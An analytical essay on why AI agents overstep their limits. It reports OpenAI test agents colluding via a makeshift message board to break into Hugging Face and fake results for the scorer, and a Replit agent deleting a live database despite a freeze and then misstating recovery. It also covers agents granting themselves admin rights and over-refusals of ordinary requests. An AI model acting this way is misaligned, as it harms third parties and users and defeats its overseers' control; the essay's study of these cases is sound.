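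OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, and many ran for days. Some found traces of one another in the package store and started leaving messages there. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, many about ways to cheat the scoring program.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. Hundreds of others dropped their own projects to help, and about 700 took part in all. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

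About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

### A stated boundary and a lax scorer

Agents were clearly told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail, which was enough to rule out breaking into another company. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The package store had flaws that let agents reach places OpenAI had tried to close off, but the agents had to exploit those flaws to get in.

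The scoring did have a gap. The agents worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right one without exploiting anything. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that flag, much as the script in the full-disk case accepted any way of freeing space.

But this gap can't explain the attack, because the agents didn't know about it. After reading a paper on ExploitGym, they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. If they had known about the gap, they could have submitted the flag and stopped.

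Many agents also had tasks that they could not complete honestly. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An impossible task gave the agents a motive to break the rules, but it isn't a specification gap in the sense used here, because the rules still forbade the attack.

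OpenAI's best evidence for blaming the instructions is an experiment it ran after the attack. It gave models the tools and standing instructions that its customers' coding agents use, which encourage them to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its level with the simpler test prompts. OpenAI changed the tools and the instructions together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Even 1% of the 700 attackers would be seven agents, and in the attack a single agent found both the credentials and the first way in.

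### Warnings from May onwards

The attack happened during a test, and earlier runs had already produced much of the behaviour, so a lack of testing by OpenAI doesn't seem to fully explain it.

In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and began adding their own. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the store down on 4 July.

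OpenAI then fixed the weakness it had found, switched to a fresh copy of the store and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The tests had picked up the warning signs, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

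OpenAI also left a narrower gap in its testing, because it resumed large-scale testing within a day of switching to the new store. A day-long trial of that store with the same model might have shown that agents could still communicate through it, although a small trial would have had fewer agents to find one another.

### What the agents wrote about the rules

METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often acknowledged this in notes they wrote as they worked, and METR found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

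A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the message board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). So at least some agents could tell acceptable from unacceptable conduct, and occasionally acted on the difference. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

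This is a disposition failure, though the agents may have thought they had some authority to act. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work. METR says that agents may have taken such requests as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that their training had included collaboration. An agent could have known that its user hadn't approved the attack and still have treated assignments on the message board as authorized.

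The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find the solutions. In METR's sample, 97 of the 100 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' runs. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and getting solutions or records for about 30%. The attack was out of bounds either way, but the motive affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop an agent that wants to know how it will be scored.

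### Limits on the investigation

METR's team had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards were adequate. The team couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it lied. The figures on motives come from this kind of analysis, and nobody checked them in detail. At least 96 of the transcripts were also unreliable because they contained actions or results that agents had faked, apparently as small tests of ways to deceive the scorer.

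OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The percentages are therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that many agents knew they were doing something they weren't allowed to do is better supported, because it is based partly on what the agents wrote.

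METR did not check OpenAI's report, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the attack.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's report describes two cases from training that resemble the attack on a small scale. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly. In the other, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent found a way to reach the hidden program and copied it.

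Both agents received a reward for behaviour that the people who designed the scoring would reject, so both cases expose specification gaps. More runs with the same scoring would only have rewarded the behaviour again. What the agents knew is less clear. The second had reason to infer that copying was unwelcome, since the task withheld the program, but OpenAI doesn't quote either agent's reasoning about whether its method was allowed.

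OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. That supports the idea that a disposition failure can start as a specification gap in training. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also trained the model with the gaps closed, as Jose and Stastny did. OpenAI also notes that people often want agents to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what training should reward.

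### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to live systems. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page adds that the agent had reportedly received repeated instructions not to make changes.

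The instructions covered the case, but the permissions didn't enforce them, because an agent doing development work could alter live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that this "should never be possible". Fortune doesn't report whether Replit had ever tested the agent under a freeze with a disposable database, which would have taken little effort.

The agent's own statements are weak evidence of what it knew. When questioned, it admitted that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reports that the agent also admitted ignoring a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But the questions themselves may have prompted these admissions. The agent was also wrong when it told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion, as he then recovered the data himself.

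The agent had the information it needed. But Fortune quotes nothing the agent wrote before the deletion, so it's unclear whether it recognised at the time that the freeze applied. It may have taken the empty results as a sign that the database was already broken.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. This separation would have protected the data whether the agent was defiant or confused, so we can infer little about the cause from the fix.

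### An agent that disabled its own email

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server. The agents had an unrestricted command line and could rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

An agent dealing with a conflict over confidential information had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the information was gone. This looks like a specification gap, because the agent's permissions did not rule out disabling the client, but an owner who wanted one message deleted would probably have objected.

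Nothing in this account suggests that the agent knew the step was unwanted. Shapira and colleagues think their agents could handle sub-tasks but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. If so, incompetence was part of the cause, which the three sorting questions don't capture well. A rule about proportionate action would help only if the agent could tell when it was overreacting.

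The study is also weaker evidence about autonomy than the agents' permissions suggest. The agents rarely took the initiative and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. In Feng and colleagues' terms, they had a lot of agency but not much autonomy. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their 11 main case studies don't provide a failure rate. The researchers also describe attacks that didn't work, including one in which an agent refused to help fake an email.

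### Sorting the five cases

In the table, "disputed" means that the available evidence supports more than one answer.

| Case | Specification gap | Testing gap | Disposition failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Disputed: the instructions ruled it out, but the scorer had a gap | Disputed: earlier runs had shown much of the behaviour | Yes |
| Changed time on a post | Yes | No | Unknown |
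| Copied software library | Yes | No | Disputed: the agent could have inferred the rule |
| Replit database | Disputed: the freeze forbade it, but the permissions allowed it | Unknown | Disputed: the agent admitted it only afterwards |
| Disabled email client | Probably | No | No sign of one |

Someone with a game designer's experience might have expected surprises in all five cases, but in the two most damaging ones, the agent did something its instructions already forbade. The changed time and the disabled email client most resemble players climbing walls with mines. In both cases, the agent used whatever its environment allowed, and no rule clearly prohibited it.

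The only case with a clear "yes" in the last column is also the only one for which investigators published many of the notes the agents wrote at the time. Anyone with the instructions and the scoring program can identify a specification gap, but a disposition failure is hard to establish without a record of the agent's reasoning, so some of the other four cases might also be disposition failures.

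### Why published incidents are a poor sample

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, but it can't be used to estimate how common each cause is, because METR included only incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. That rule excludes agents that innocently exploited a specification gap, so the list consists largely of disposition failures.

The sources are uneven too. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, including 13 from the report on Claude Mythos Preview. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. Anthropic's share may be large only because it publishes more than its competitors.

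In 25 of the listed incidents, the agent combined overreach with some deception, and in five, it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent on the list effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent that succeeded in this would be less likely to be on the list.

A hypothetical example shows how much selective publication can distort the record. Suppose 1,000 failures consist of 600 specification gaps, 300 testing gaps and 100 disposition failures. If companies publish 1% of the first two kinds and 20% of the third, the public will see six specification gaps, three testing gaps and 20 disposition failures. Disposition failures will make up 69% of published cases but only 10% of all failures.

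The bias probably runs in that direction, because an agent that knowingly breaks a rule makes a better story than one that misreads a vague request. Specification gaps are also easy to miss because they pass the scoring, as happened in the full-disk case.

Disclosures can also cluster. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents after OpenAI did. Companies may therefore have been more willing to disclose incidents in months with many reports.

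Even a well-documented incident doesn't show how often such failures occur. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, and many of them had turned to the message board because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents all at once. But several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, so parts of the behaviour were not rare.

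*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes don't provide enough information to understand incidents involving agents, and gives users' prompts as an example of what would be useful. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to run independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents. Better reporting and independent investigations would make the causes of individual cases clearer, but the cases still wouldn't be a random sample.

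### How strong the wider evidence is

Experiments can measure rates, but their results may not generalise to real use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as reward hacking and strategic deception. Three of the reviewers independently graded each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered that property's full scope, and would generalise to real use.

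The reviewers rated the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", and gave the same rating to the evidence for reward hacking, which came from two studies. That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. No study scored highly on generalising to real use. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

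The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and its finding that the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness (knowledge of themselves and their circumstances) already looks out of date. Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, often considered whether it was being tested.

Uuk and colleagues asked about real use when they graded experiments, and the same question is worth asking of incidents. The attack on Hugging Face damaged a real company, which no planted exploit does, but it involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, running with safeguards off on many tasks that may have been impossible. The Replit deletion happened to a customer using a commercial product, but the evidence of what the agent knew is its own confession. Showing that disposition failures are common in the agents people use would take cases that combine ordinary use with a good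 record of the agent's reasoning, and neither incident does.

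## Whether a specification can cover strategies nobody foresaw

Developers have to write rules for agents before they know what the agents will do. But a rule can cover a strategy nobody foresaw, because it doesn't have to mention the strategy. For example, a $500 limit on a company credit card applies even to purchases that nobody in the finance department has imagined.

How much a rule's writer must foresee depends on the kind of rule. A rule can govern the agent's method, its result, or what it may access and change, or it can state a general principle that the agent has to interpret. The full-disk case shows how these kinds differ. In its first version, the agent deleted 400 gigabytes of customer records because nothing in its instructions, permissions or scoring ruled this out.

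### Four rules for the full disk

A rule about routes might be "don't delete anything from the records folder". It would have stopped this deletion, but not an agent that overwrote each scan with a tiny, unreadable copy, or one that deleted the firm's accounts from another folder. Each of these needs its own rule, and someone has to think of the problem before writing one. The administrator could instead list the permitted steps, such as emptying the cache and compressing old logs. That would exclude bad routes nobody had thought of, but also good ones.

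A rule about results might require disk usage below 70% and every customer record still readable at the end. Deleting, overwriting or otherwise destroying the records would break this rule. The administrator has to know that the records matter but doesn't have to guess how an agent might lose them. The rule doesn't protect the accounts, which are an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. An agent could also satisfy the rule by moving the records to a public website, where they would still be readable. A check at the end comes too late to prevent damage, unless the agent was working on a copy.

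A rule about effects and access might let the agent change only temporary files and logs, and block its internet access. If software enforces the rule, it prevents the deletion, the overwriting and the upload, even in the third version of the case, where the agent knowingly ignores its instructions. The agent can still do damage inside the permitted area, for instance by changing a log that the firm needs for a lawsuit. The rule also fails if the enforcement has flaws like those in OpenAI's package store.

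Such a limit can also make the task impossible. Removing 400 gigabytes cut usage from 95% to 61%, so the disk holds about 1,180 gigabytes, and the agent has to free about 295. If the temporary files and logs come to only 100 gigabytes, the agent can't succeed without breaking the limit. An agent given a tight limit should therefore probably be able to stop and ask for help, an option that sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating on impossible tasks.

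A general principle might be "don't destroy anything the firm would want to keep". This covers the records, the accounts, the logs and anything else the administrator forgot. It covers more than the other three rules, but it works only if the agent has the right information and acts on it, which didn't happen in any of the three versions of the case.

Only rules about routes require anyone to foresee strategies. The other rules require someone to anticipate what matters, what the agent will need to access, or what it will understand. That is still difficult, but it is a different problem from predicting that players will use mines to climb walls.

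In their study of vague instructions, Ji and colleagues used rules about effects to score agents. For each task, they listed the objects the agent should change and those it should leave alone, and software compared the system before and after the run. They didn't need a list of bad commands, and the same two lists worked for all 32 versions of a task's instructions. They concede that this method may occasionally mark down a sensible alternative. The test systems were also small enough for someone to list the relevant objects, which is much harder on a real company's network.

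Effects are also harder to contain when many things depend on the same mechanism. In live deployments and infrastructure, one change to routing or alerts can affect a whole system. Agents exceeded the permitted scope in 59.8% of runs on live deployment tasks and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure tasks, compared with at most 37.6% in any other area.

### Keeping the story going

Game designers face a version of this problem when a story depends on a character the player might try to kill. Many role-playing games make such characters invulnerable. Larian, the studio that made *Baldur's Gate 3*, prefers to let players kill them and to make sure the story can still continue.

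In a talk reported by GamesRadar, Mihail Kostov, who worked on the game's scripting, said it would be easy to block players, but Larian doesn't like to do that. The studio aims to "ensure that the game is always completable from start to finish" without breaking the story's logic, as bringing characters back to life unexplained would. If players leave the Netherstones, which the main plot requires, in a factory and then blow it up, a group of kobolds can recover them.

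According to PC Gamer, a companion called Shadowheart has at least 24 ways of getting another essential object to players who have missed it. This is part of what Larian calls "n+1" design, in which the designers add a fallback for players who have ruined all the other routes, however many there are.

This rule is about results, so the designers have to foresee that a player might lose an object, but not how. Implementing it still took a lot of detailed planning, as the 24 deliveries show. According to PC Gamer, Kostov thinks the effort is worthwhile because players experiment more when they know they can vaporise a quest character, see the story react and still finish the game.

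The administrator of the full server could do something similar by sending every deleted file to a holding folder for 30 days. The folder would have to be on another disk for deletions to free any space. If the agent then chose a terrible strategy, the administrator could still undo it. This wouldn't help if the agent emailed the records to a stranger, because nobody can take the email back.

### OpenAI's scopes and Anthropic's reliance on judgement

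AI companies also write general rules for their models, and these rules have to apply to tasks the companies have never seen. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the models in its products should behave. The passages on autonomy discussed here come from the edition of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further update on 18 August 2026, but the changes listed there mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities, with no mention of autonomy.

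Under these rules, an agent and its user must share a clear understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy". The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. It can come from the product's design or from a conversation before the task. OpenAI wants scopes written in a form that software can check, with entries such as permitted tools, maximum cost and deadline. The agent must stay within its scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's interest.

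Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects small and prefer reversible steps. Before an irreversible step, it should try to reduce the risk, for example by making a backup or doing a trial run. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the approved reply offers to archive them instead. An agent that handled the full disk this way would have shown the administrator a list of files before deleting any.

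The agent must also follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. It should consider what the user plausibly wants, but it may not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. When the user's goals are unclear, it should try to avoid irreversible harm. Interpreting instructions this way therefore limits what the agent does more often than it expands it.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI writes so much down. A public text lets people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a bug or intended, and specific guidance makes models more predictable, since they rarely know a user's whole situation. OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence doesn't settle which values should win when they conflict, and that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and autonomous. But it accepts that no written constitution can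 anticipate every case, and it expects trust in autonomous systems to depend increasingly on dispositions such as staying within scope and avoiding bad surprises.

The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, but Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to writing detailed rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and that violations of them are easier to spot. Its main objection is that rules don't cover every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly.

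Anthropic also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn a broader lesson than anyone intended. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to prioritize protecting itself over helping. Jose and Stastny's results make this more plausible, since their models learned to exploit faulty tests and then misbehaved in unrelated settings.

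The two approaches differ mainly in emphasis, as OpenAI also asks for judgement and Anthropic also has fixed rules. A written scope is more useful for deciding who was at fault after an accident, because investigators can compare the agent's actions with a standard that existed beforehand. Judgement is more useful when whoever wrote the scope forgot something. Neither is enough if the agent is inclined to ignore what it has understood, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

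### Using disagreement to find faults in the rules

General principles can conflict in situations their writers never considered. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for such conflicts. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write requests in which a reply had to trade one value against the other.

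In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Doing the task as requested conflicts with what is good for the business. The researchers also produced versions of each request in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. After they removed refusals and incomplete results, more than 410,000 requests remained.

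Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. Each model's answer received a score for each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure. If six models score 5 and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

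To find out whether disagreement between models reveals faults in written rules, the researchers tested five OpenAI models that are all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied, though one of the judges, o3, was also one of the five being tested. All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed little and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most, which is nearly 14 times as often. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules.

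In some of these cases, the rules contradicted each other. The Model Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid giving dangerous information. When a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, a model would break the first rule by refusing and the second by answering.

In other cases, the rules left something out. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, and all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed all the answers because no rule favoured the more helpful ones.

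This method partly avoids the oracle problem, because nobody has to know the right answer before the test. People can look at where the results differ, then read the rules and decide what is wrong. This supports the argument that testing can find specification gaps too. A developer could adapt the method to agents by giving several models the full disk and comparing which files each one changes. If some delete the records and others archive them, the instructions probably have a gap, even if the script passes every run.

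Searching for disagreement between models can't find a mistake they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider a breach of the Model Spec's rule about presenting any point of view. A shared failure can also come from similar training rather than a fault in the rules.

The results also depend heavily on the judges. Any two of them agreed on about 70% of answers. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The judges disagree partly because the rules are unclear, and they often read the same sentence in different ways, but their disagreement makes the number of real faults uncertain.

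The search also covered only a small part of what could go wrong. The researchers sampled less than 3% of the about 5.5 million possible pairs in a list of 3,307 values. They tested conversations rather than actions, and only conflicts between values already on the list. Shield farming in *StarCraft*, for example, came from an overlooked interaction between rules, not a conflict between two stated values.

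### Asking the user

An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can also ask about it. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They based 100 programming tasks on freelance jobs from Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a client, played by another model that had the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

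| Model | No questions | After asking | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the performance GPT-5.6 Luna had lost because the request was incomplete, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Of the nine models the researchers tested with questions allowed, GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 67%. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, agents later answered questions about it incorrectly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time, depending on the model.

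These conditions favoured asking, because the agents were instructed to clarify critical details and the client was always available. The results show the value of the missing information, but not whether an agent would notice on its own that something was missing.

Ji and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask questions, and they varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% to 45% of runs, depending on the harness, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7%. Agents asked more often when it was unclear which object the user meant, but not consistently more often when a mistake would do more damage. Ji and colleagues think this is because an unclear target suggests an obvious question, such as which branch to delete, while danger doesn't suggest a particular question. If so, asking may not help much in the full-disk case, because the administrator's instruction was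 clear about the disk and the target, and nothing in it would have prompted a question about customer records.

Asking more often isn't always better, because unnecessary questions waste the user's time. *CLEAT* (2026) compares methods of training agents to ask questions. It finds that agents trained with different methods can ask about vague requests at similar rates but differ substantially in how well they judge which requests need a question.

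### When the user doesn't know either

Questions also can't supply information the user doesn't have. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 64 software and research tasks in which the user doesn't know some of the requirements, but the agent can discover them from the project. In the main example, an online shop's payments keep timing out, and the owner asks for a way to retry them. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through. An agent that just adds the retry will charge customers twice.

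Eight leading models succeeded on 61% to 83% of these tasks at the first attempt when given the full requirements, but on 3% to 28% when given only the user's partial instructions. When told to treat the instructions as evidence of what the user needs, rather than as a complete specification, the models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first attempt than when told to follow the instructions literally.

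A general principle can improve an agent's work on requirements that nobody stated, but current models still miss many of them. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs. The most common problem, with 25 cases, was that the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up. In another 21, the agent's own check revealed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. These agents failed because they made poor use of information they could already access, whereas a real user's unstated requirements may not be recorded anywhere.

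### What limits and discretion cost

The 25 invented rules show the main drawback of relying on interpretation. Someone who tells an agent to do what the firm would want lets the agent decide what that is, and may not learn what it decided until afterwards. Two agents can reach different conclusions from the same text, as Zhang and colleagues' judges did, even if neither intends to cheat.

Tight limits also block good strategies that nobody foresaw. If AlphaGo's developers had allowed only moves that human experts would make, it couldn't have played Move 37. An agent that may change only temporary files and logs can't free space by losslessly compressing the customer records or removing duplicate scans. This loss is easy to overlook because good ideas that the agent never tried don't appear in a log, as blocked deletions do.

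Zhang and colleagues found examples among chat models. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, apparently because of a safety filter aimed at biological weapons. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the Rust programming language, although smaller models treated the request as harmless.

An agent can recover some of these lost solutions by asking for more freedom. Under the Model Spec, it should tell the user if a wider scope would substantially improve the result. But OpenAI warns that people asked to confirm too many trivial actions may start approving everything out of habit. Claude Code's users approved more than 90% of its permission prompts.

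Whether a limit is worthwhile depends largely on whether anyone can undo the mistakes it prevents. Suppose a limit blocks a useful solution in 5% of runs, adding an hour of work for the administrator each time, and prevents the permanent loss of $50,000 worth of records in one run in 1,000. Over 1,000 runs, it adds 50 hours of work and saves $50,000 on average, which is probably worthwhile. If the server keeps hourly snapshots and restoring the records takes ten minutes, the same limit adds 50 hours of work to save ten minutes. Developers can therefore give an agent more freedom if they make more of its actions reversible.
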